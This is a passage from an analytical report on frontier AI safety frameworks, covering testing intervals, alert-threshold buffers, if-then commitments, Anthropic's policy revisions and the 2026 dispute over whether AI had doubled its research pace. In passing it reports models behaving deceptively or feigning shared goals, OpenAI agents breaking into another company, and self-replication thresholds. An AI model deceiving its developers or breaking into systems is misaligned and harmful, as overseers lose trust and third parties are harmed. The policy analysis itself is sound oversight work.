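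In February 2025, Google replaced both of its figures with a promise to test its most powerful models "regularly", and to test any model that might show an exceptional gain. Its passage on testing gives no reason for the change, but a likely one is that effective compute had become a poorer guide to capability. Two months later, OpenAI said that advances in reasoning allowed it to improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A developer that tested only after a sixfold increase in compute could miss such improvements.

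Google added a useful provision that lets it test more often or move the alert threshold if progress is too fast for its buffer. In principle this is better than a fixed factor of six, which doesn't account for how quickly a company gets through it. But nobody outside Google can tell whether it has made such an adjustment, or whether it should have.

The same revision removed autonomy as a separate risk. In 2024 the danger threshold for autonomy had been a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented computers. Google said that its new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk, and that fairly basic security would be enough against people misusing such a model. The change left self-replication without its own danger threshold, and therefore without a buffer.

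Under version 3.1 (April 2026), the latest listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, Google carries out a full assessment before a new model's first external release, except for some low-risk releases. It uses lighter tests to check whether later versions of the model have gained enough ability to undermine the case for their safety, and repeats the full assessment if they have. Because this schedule depends on releases, it sets no maximum number of months between full assessments. If nine months passed between them, the alert in the example would have to be set at 7 hours.

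Google also describes its alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the danger thresholds. The alert in the example is at an eighth of the danger threshold, or less if progress is fast, which is hard to call marginal. Google defines alert thresholds only for its critical levels, which include the two for AI research. The level for stealth and situational awareness is a "tracked" one, and Google tests how close a model is to it without setting an alert threshold.

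The danger threshold for AI research has also become vaguer. In 2024 Google's example was a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress. In February 2025 it was a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress. The current wording has no number, so both ends of the buffer are now undefined and its size can't be measured.

In its 2025 announcement, OpenAI promised a growing set of automated evaluations that could keep up with more frequent changes, plus "deep dives" by experts, but it didn't commit to a fixed testing interval. OpenAI's "High" level might serve as an early warning for its "Critical" level, though the company didn't present it as a buffer or state how much progress separates the two.

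Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on testing frequency because they didn't commit to a regular schedule. Only Anthropic specified both a time interval and a compute interval, and it got full marks. Anthropic released a third version of its policy during the study, however, so the score may not describe its current rules. That version also ended the company's unilateral pledge to pause.

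| Policy | When the developer tests |
|---|---|
| Google, May 2024 | Every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning |
| Google, February 2025 | "Regularly", and after signs of an exceptional gain |
| Google, April 2026 | Before the first external release, and again after a large enough gain |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No fixed interval; frequent automated tests with expert tests in addition |
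| Anthropic, as scored by Stelling and colleagues | At fixed intervals of both time and compute |
| Naver, as scored by Stelling and colleagues | Every three months or when performance increases sixfold |
| Microsoft, as scored by Stelling and colleagues | At least every six months |
| METR's template | Every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months |

The study scored companies' written commitments, not their practices, so a developer with a vague policy may still test often. Naver, a South Korean internet company, received nearly full marks, but Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies behind the leaders may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

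Vagueness matters more now that these policies have legal consequences. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management. In California, SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A promise to test regularly is much harder to break than a promise to test every three months, so the law may encourage companies to leave the numbers out unless regulators ask for them.

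### What a larger buffer costs

An early alert is more likely to come in time, but also more likely to come long before anyone needs it. Suppose a developer considers doubling times of 89 days, 4 months and 7 months equally likely, and does the same for true elicitation gaps of a factor of 1 (no gap), 2 and 4. This gives nine cases. The table counts them for each of four alert thresholds, assuming that the model scored just below the threshold at the previous test.

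| Alert threshold | Response finishes in time | Response finishes at least six months early |
|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | 3 of 9 cases | 1 of 9 |
| 20 hours | 5 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| 12 hours | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| 6 hours | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

The last column in effect counts false alarms, because a developer whose response finishes six months early could have ignored the warning, waited for two more quarterly tests and still finished in time. The 20-hour alert, based on the central estimates, is in time in little more than half the cases.

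The values from the earlier example show when the extra false alarms are worth it. In that example, a model at the danger threshold has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100, and a response costs 12. This calculation counts the whole cost as wasted whenever the response is six months early. Lowering the alert from 20 hours to 12 prevents a further 2.2 of expected loss and wastes a further 1.3, so it is worth doing. Lowering it from 12 hours to 6 prevents another 2.2 but wastes another 2.7, so it is worth doing only if the chance of the loss is above 12%.

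This probably overstates the downside of early alerts slightly, because protection that is ready six months early still has some use. It also leaves out that repeated false alarms make people less willing to respond, and this omission understates the downside.

A developer can avoid some of the cost by setting two alerts. Suppose a 12-hour result leads only to monthly testing and a few cheap precautions. With monthly tests and a four-month doubling time, the alert for the expensive response can be set at 28 hours. The developer could also use the additional results to measure how fast its own models are improving. If the doubling time were 89 days, it would lower the second alert to 19 hours. This works only if evaluators can run a usable test every month, which is the best reason to develop automated tests.

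After a false alarm, the developer will want to raise the threshold. Google's framework allows this, and sometimes it will be the right decision. But a developer in a hurry could also use that provision to dismiss a correct warning. Recording the doubling time, response time and elicitation allowance behind the original threshold makes this harder, because the developer then has to show which of them was wrong.

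## Committing in advance to act on a warning

An alert threshold is useful only if somebody acts when a model reaches it. By then the developer may have a launch date and rivals a few months behind, so it has strong reasons to dispute the result. With an if-then commitment, the developer decides how to respond before anyone knows which product the response will delay.

A complete commitment has a trigger, a list of required measures, a named person or body that decides whether the trigger has occurred, and a default action if the measures aren't ready. Developers usually publish their commitments in a safety policy. *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices* introduced the name "responsible scaling policy" for a document that states which capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue.

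Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gave an example in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. The trigger is a model that can advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights. If it can't meet these conditions, it should not deploy or even store the model. In practice, the developer would probably have to pause development once a model showed signs of approaching this capability.

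### The case for deciding early

Karnofsky argues that people who disagree about the danger can support the same commitment. Those who expect the capability soon also expect protective measures soon, while those who think it is decades away expect the commitment to require little more than testing. A developer doesn't have to slow its work on models that are far from the trigger. Its evaluators know what to look for, and the developer can forecast when it will need each measure and hire people in time.

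The time a commitment saves depends on how long the developer would otherwise have spent deciding. In the earlier 42-day example, deciding took 3 days. The table varies that figure and keeps the other 39 days fixed, with lead time again anywhere from 0 to 120 days.

| Time spent deciding after the warning | Response time | Chance of finishing in time | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 69 days | 43% | 1.36 |
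| 3 days | 42 days | 65% | 3.16 |
| None, because the developer decided beforehand | 39 days | 68% | 3.36 |

A commitment therefore saves little time if the developer would have decided in three days anyway, but a lot if it would have taken a month. It saves more if it leads the developer to do some of the 39 days of work before the warning.

Karnofsky acknowledged that the idea was new and that commitments might not be ready if dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years. He also thought they were a poor fit for risks that build up through many small incidents, and he did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

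### One autonomy commitment, rewritten

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to writing an "affirmative case" once a model crossed a threshold for automated AI research called AI R&D-4, which was roughly the ability to do all of a junior researcher's work (Anthropic, 2026). In it, the company had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them.

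Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready. This duty began only when a model crossed the threshold for those safeguards, which left no time to prepare. The quoted wording gives no deadline, and the company itself judged what level of risk was acceptable.

With an alert threshold, a deadline and a default, the commitment might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

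- **Alert.** The commitment applies if a model completes half of a fixed, private set of research tasks that would each take an experienced researcher 20 hours. It also applies if the evaluators can't tell whether the model has reached that level.
- **Deadline.** The evaluators have one month to run the test and confirm the result. The company then has four months to finish the affirmative case and the measures it describes, and an outside reviewer must approve them.
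- **Default.** If the reviewer has not approved them by then, the company may not train a more capable model, and no model may start a training run without a person's approval. Both restrictions last until the reviewer approves.

The 20 hours come from the buffer calculation in the previous section, which assumes that a junior researcher's work corresponds to tasks of about 160 hours. If the test begins on 1 March, the evaluators have until 1 April and the company has until 1 August.

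The default matters most if people still disagree on 1 August. Work could continue under the original commitment while they argued about whether the risk was acceptable, but the rewritten one stops the riskiest work, so the people who want to resume it have a reason to finish the safety case. The developer should also agree not to loosen the commitment for any model that has already triggered an alert.

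### Whether the trigger comes early enough

In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), Siméon Campos, writing as simeon_c, objected that these policies didn't state how much risk is acceptable, a basic step in risk management. In the United States, for example, a nuclear reactor design must keep the estimated frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. AI developers named dangerous capabilities without estimating how likely a catastrophe was before a model reached those capabilities. Outsiders therefore couldn't hold a developer to a stated level of risk, and the developer could more easily move its thresholds later.

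Campos proposed that experts and forecasters estimate, among other things, the annual chance that a catastrophic accident would happen before the tests for the next safety level gave a warning. This chance is worth estimating for any early-warning evaluation, although the estimates would be rough.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped refine and promote the policies, was more favourable. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he put the chance that Anthropic's first trigger would come before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. He thought a very good policy, implemented effectively, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. According to a comment under the post, the tenfold figure reflects the chance of getting evidence of the danger before a catastrophe.

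But the evidence also has to arrive early enough for the developer to respond. If 90% of catastrophes would come after a warning and the response always worked, 10% of the risk would remain. If the developer finished responding in time after only 65% of those warnings, as in the 42-day example, about 42% of the risk would remain, and the policy would cut it by a factor of only 2.4. Christiano's figure assumes very good implementation, and this calculation shows how much that assumption depends on response time.

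Campos and Christiano agreed that voluntary policies couldn't replace regulation, and both had doubts about the word "responsible". Christiano accepted that people could reasonably refuse to apply it to private companies that caused a 1% risk of extinction. They differed mainly in what they compared the policies with. Campos used practice in other dangerous industries, where a company that can't show its risks are acceptable has failed. Christiano used what AI companies would probably do without the policies, which he expected to be less than they would do with them.

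### Triggers that move as models approach them

Campos's worry about moving thresholds was reasonable. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records several changes that loosened the company's original commitments.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that reached the self-replication threshold no longer automatically needed stronger protection; it got more testing, and Anthropic prepared safeguards faster | Abilities at that level didn't require the stronger protection |
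| October 2024 | Anthropic removed its sixfold safety buffer | Evaluation science couldn't support a precise figure |
| October 2024 | The maximum time between full assessments rose from three months to six | Frequent deadlines left too little time for better tests |
| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer had to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | Dangerous capabilities don't fall neatly into levels |
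| May 2025 | The security standard for the next level excluded more kinds of insider | Theft by insiders had little effect on the risks in question |

The self-replication change was defensible because it turned a danger threshold that Anthropic considered too low into something like an alert threshold. The company also added triggers, including one for AI research in October 2024. But the March 2025 change removed a requirement that Christiano had singled out as particularly valuable, and the May 2025 change narrowed a standard that Anthropic activated that same month.

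Anthropic also reported in October 2024 that it had missed some of its original requirements. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Failing to establish the buffer is more serious than finishing three days late, because the buffer was meant to give the company time to respond.

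A 2025 proposal would make commitments retroactive to keep developers from moving their triggers. Developers would act on what they would have promised in, say, 2020. Someone writing then might well have called for a pause if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done both, or come close, so under the proposal developers should now pause until safety researchers agree on the necessary measures and companies have implemented them.

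This is a useful check on people who have gradually become used to alarming behaviour, but it is a weak rule for decisions, because nobody made the promise and people choosing the imaginary trigger already know what has happened. A deceptive answer in an artificial test might also have alarmed someone in 2020 more than it should have. Researchers could take a very long time to agree, so the pause has no clear end. It would be better to test current models against triggers that developers published and later withdrew, such as Anthropic's original self-replication threshold. If a model reaches one, the developer should explain why it no longer considers that dangerous.

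### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the new version removed this language. The new version also separated the measures Anthropic planned to take whatever its competitors did from recommendations for the whole industry.

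Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, keeps this division. For automated AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Making that argument would probably require security against theft by states. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve it if the case for continuing relies heavily on the risk from other developers.

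Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected. In biology, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Second, governments had become more concerned with competitiveness than safety. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone.

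Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the revision, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready by then without a pause, potentially lasting years, or restrictions with a similar effect. He thought some companies close behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity.

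His most interesting argument is that the commitment could bias the evaluations. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it would have to slow down or pause, which would badly hurt the company and bring little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

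That is good evidence that a developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own trigger, but weaker evidence against attaching consequences to the trigger. An outside evaluator would have less reason to avoid an inconvenient finding, and Anthropic could have kept the pledge and moved the decision outside the company. Its current policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions, or if the Trust asks for it.

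The argument from ambiguity also depends on whom the evidence has to convince. Persuading governments or competitors to slow down may require proof that the risk is high. A developer can act on its own much earlier, when it can no longer show that the risk is low. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it activated stronger protection for a model it had not shown to be dangerous. An early-warning evaluation is most useful at this early stage, so a commitment should tie it to measures the developer can take without persuading others.

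thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the company's honesty but argued that it had broken promises on which people had relied. This would make it harder to trust Anthropic, and harder for laboratories and governments to coordinate. Under the second version, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards and the added risk from Anthropic was small. Now, thezvi pointed out, Anthropic was willing to reach the thresholds first.

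Anthropic and its critics disagree about how firm the old promise was. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Karnofsky replied to similar complaints that he had seen few specifics about who promised what, but he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding commitment.

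thezvi concluded that Anthropic now had no commitments, only statements of intent. That goes slightly too far, because the company still promises to maintain its existing protections and publish its assessments. But outsiders can no longer point to a test result that would oblige it to stop while a careless competitor is close behind.

Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway and preferred an honest policy to one it wouldn't follow. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They suggested that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't require its competitors to cooperate, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deployed models above a certain level.

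Karnofsky also predicted that no leading company would unilaterally slow down significantly because of such a policy. A few months later, OpenAI paused some work because Astra might be at the "Critical" level in its framework, which counts partly against his prediction. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, so it's hard to say how much the written commitment contributed.

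### How a lead over rivals buys time

If lead time is shorter than response time, a developer has to postpone the irreversible decision by at least the difference, *R* − *L*. It can do so without being overtaken if it is ahead of its nearest rival by more than the length of the delay. Suppose a warning comes two months before the decision and the response takes four months, so the developer has to wait two months. If its nearest rival is three months behind, the developer is still a month ahead when it resumes. If the rival is only one month behind, the rival reaches the same decision a month before the developer's protection is ready, and may go ahead without any protection.

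Faster preparation therefore makes the response more likely to finish in time and reduces the lead the developer needs. Security also protects the developer's lead because, as Karnofsky noted in 2024, a rival that steals the weights and takes few precautions may gain an advantage over the developer.

Policies account for rivals through escape clauses, which let a developer drop a commitment if others don't follow it. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's clause expanded. In 2023 it covered an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any developer that had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has made weaker commitments by default and promised stronger ones only under certain conditions.

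Under its current policy, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. Both require a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

| Competitors' position | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
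| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| At least one close competitor with weak or unknown safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The third row covers the cases the first two leave out and isn't a category in Anthropic's policy. It is probably the most likely case, because companies keep so much of their work secret. Anthropic remains free to pause and says it would "strongly consider" it, but a planner can't count on a pause that Anthropic hasn't yet decided to make. The first commitment also starts only when Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, so it provides no safety buffer.

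OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a narrower escape clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and assess that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Outsiders can check a release more easily than a forecast of what a competitor will soon build. But the clause doesn't cover a rival that uses a dangerous model only internally.

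The rewritten commitment also needs such a clause, or the company will probably abandon it under pressure. The clause could limit the ban on training more capable models to the length of the company's estimated lead over rivals, say three months. The board would then have to extend the ban or publish its reasons for lifting it. The rule that a person must approve every training run is much less of a burden, so it could stay in place whatever rivals did.

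### What the law adds

Current law mostly requires developers to write, publish and follow their plans. California's SB 53 does this, and New York's RAISE Act will once it applies. SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, according to Williams and Freund. These duties make it harder to hide a warning. But the developer sets its own thresholds, and neither law requires it to stop training when a model reaches one. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that regulation had not come close to requiring a pause under particular circumstances.

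A company can also keep its voluntary promises separate from its legal duties. Anthropic covers compliance with laws such as SB 53 in other documents, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't necessarily violate the law.

The European Union goes furthest. Companies that sign its Code of Practice agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but they set the criteria themselves. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. This power could end a release in Europe, but it concerns models on the market, so it is poorly suited to stopping a laboratory in California from letting an unreleased model direct its research.

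A developer could make the rewritten commitment legally enforceable by including it in the framework it publishes under SB 53. California could then fine the developer for ignoring the default. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far less than the largest companies would lose by delaying an important model for a month.

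## Judging an unclear result: Anthropic's AI research threshold in 2026

The rewritten commitment in the previous section applies even if the evaluators can't tell whether a model has reached the alert threshold. Anthropic was in almost that position in the second half of 2026. Its models were clearly speeding up its researchers' work, but it was hard to tell whether the speedup was large enough to cross a threshold in the company's policy. On 9 November Anthropic published a system card in which it judged that its newest model had not met the threshold. The next day it declared that the company had met it.

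### Two routes to the threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the ordinary pace at which models improve. Anthropic must "observe or expect" this doubling, and it must be plausible that AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of it. It must also seem likely that the trend, if it continues, will speed up progress even more.

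The older threshold, AI R&D-4, depended on what a single model could do. A company can meet the new threshold through the second route even if every model still needs human supervision.

The policy compares the current pace with both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. The two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, which is close to METR's estimate for October. Without AI, the pace would be 1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 1.18 times the old rate, so AI has made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before for AI alone to double the pace.

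*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses the second baseline and concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic. The threshold requires AI to cause only a substantial part of the doubling, which supports this reading. But careful people who agree on every measurement could still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold because they chose different baselines.

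The policy also distinguishes doubling progress from doubling researchers' productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated productivity from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. This is a personal opinion that some of Kwa's colleagues reject. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff put the benefit much higher, at about 12 times by October.

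Neither figure measures the pace of progress, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run. Suppose an advance takes ten days, four for writing code and six for running experiments. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the advance takes 6.5 days, and progress is 1.54 times as fast. Making the coding 12 times faster raises that to only 1.58.

### Lagging and leading indicators

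Benchmark scores are a lagging indicator of the pace of research, meaning they change only after the pace has begun to change. Researchers have to think of an improvement, test it and train a model with it before evaluators can score that model, so a rising trend in scores reflects research already done.

It takes even longer to recognise that a trend has changed. Suppose scores have been rising by 15 points a year and a new model then does better than expected. The pace may have doubled to 30 points a year, or the model may be a one-time jump of 7.5 points, after which the old pace will continue. Either way, scores will have risen by 15 points after six months. After a year, they will have risen by 30 points if the pace doubled and by 22.5 if it didn't, and evaluators can probably tell which happened. By then, if the pace did double, the company will have made two years' worth of progress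 at the old pace.

Anthropic had this problem with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results. It first described the improvement in its models as a one-time jump. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, which thezvi quotes, it wrote that a change in slope now fit the scores better.

A leading indicator has to measure the research itself. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, "led" less than 1% of its AI research in February and 26% in August. The full effect of this large increase would show only in later models. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the work Claude led may have been the easiest. Even if that work took no human time and human time was the only constraint, the same staff could do only about 1.35 times as much. Most of the gain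 needed to double their output would have to come from AI helping with the work that people still led.

METR had already asked Anthropic for more leading indicators. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised the company's February risk report for relying on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but partly because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests. It added that the report left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

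### The August risk report

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August and covered its models up to 15 July. The company said publicly that its leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the 2025 speedup, but believed that its models had been important in keeping the faster trend going.

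The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2 and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

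METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

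Anthropic's public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading. The difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the error in any measurement of this kind, and readers had no way to know how close the estimate was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic would have been clearer still if it had published the estimate with its range and said it couldn't tell which side of the threshold it was on.

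If Anthropic had committed to treating "can't tell" as a warning, it would have had to respond in August, about three months before it declared the threshold met. OpenAI held back its largest training run for only 39 days, and most of Anthropic's teams needed about three months for the company's security work that spring, so a large part of a response could have been complete by November.

### METR's estimate of the pace

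On the same day, METR published a second assessment, which estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

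METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens to run its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR's staff could see the scores of unreleased models but, as Brinsa notes, neither requested nor received permission to try the models.

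Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

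METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration by October. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought that factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Critics have proposed other readings of the scores. Mythos was a much larger model than its predecessors, and a larger training run often brings a one-time gain. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the philosopher Toby Ord allowed for this gain and got an acceleration of only about 1.4. Using a similar approach, dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fitted METR's chart well.

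nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments begun that year, accepts that the pace has roughly doubled but questions the cause. OpenAI's models showed a similar doubling in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning simply reached Anthropic later. In that case the acceleration would be real but wouldn't meet the threshold, because AI would not have caused enough of it.

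This idea gets some support from METR's finding that the acceleration was only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR said the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier progress was understated or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Naam, who thinks benchmark trends overstate progress on real work, adds that Anthropic hasn't released usage data as detailed as OpenAI's.

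The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whom Rodriguez cites, gives the best reply to these critics. He says the benchmark scores were just the part of METR's analysis that Anthropic left unredacted, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. An outsider using only the public scores could reasonably settle on anything from about 1.4 to 2, and would have to trust METR to be confident in the top of that range.

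### What the redactions hid

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's two publications. METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks.

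This is a good reason to hide research methods, because a method that spreads to every developer shortens everyone's lead time. It is a weaker reason to hide forecasts, because a forecast that the next model will score ten points higher reveals something about Anthropic's position but very little about how to build the model.

### How "less than 2" became "met"

The published estimates of acceleration rose during the autumn. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's September system card for Opus 5.5 gave a figure of at least 1.5. The Haiku 5.5 card raised this to 1.7, and METR then estimated 1.9. METR said its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

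The leading indicator behind the 1.97 had therefore come close to 2 several months before the benchmark estimates did. A leading indicator should move first, but this one case could be a coincidence, and the indicator may not have measured quite the same thing as the benchmarks.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of its filing.

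| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Acceleration is below a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Share filing | The company may not identify a significant acceleration until after it has occurred |
| 2 November | First amendment | This has already happened in the past; the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, but has designated no current model as exceeding it |
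| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model hasn't met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible because the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's progress across models. thezvi still argues that Mythos 5.2 meets the threshold by itself. The card's estimate of the acceleration was 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28), and 32 of 100 repeated fits gave 2 or more, so Anthropic could not rule out a doubling.

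thezvi is right that the evidence didn't justify a confident "no", but it didn't establish a "yes" either, since 68 of the fits were below 2. The better choice depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If the chance of a doubling is 32%, declaring the threshold met is worthwhile when a missed crossing costs more than about 2.1 times as much as a false declaration (0.68 ÷ 0.32). Version 3.0 of the policy removed the unilateral pledge to pause, so a false declaration now costs Anthropic much less than it once would have. That favours declaring early.

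thezvi also thinks it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to keep it below the threshold. METR had tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released model. The difference is suggestive, but it could have other causes, and thezvi gives no direct evidence of a motive.

The released model is the wrong one to judge by, because the pace of research depends on the models Anthropic's own staff use. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models in METR's data, with training runs that finished in July, August–September and September–October. thezvi identifies Mythos 5.2 as a variant of the second. Anthropic had therefore already trained a newer model when it published its assessment of Mythos 5.2, and the newer model was probably more relevant to the pace of its research.

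### Declaring a threshold on expectation

The main argument for acting on expectations is that observation comes too late. In the earlier example, a developer needed about a year to tell a doubled pace from a one-time jump. If it waited that long and then needed four months to respond, its models would make 32 months' worth of progress at the ordinary pace before the protection was ready. Acting on a forecast makes the threshold work more like an alert threshold.

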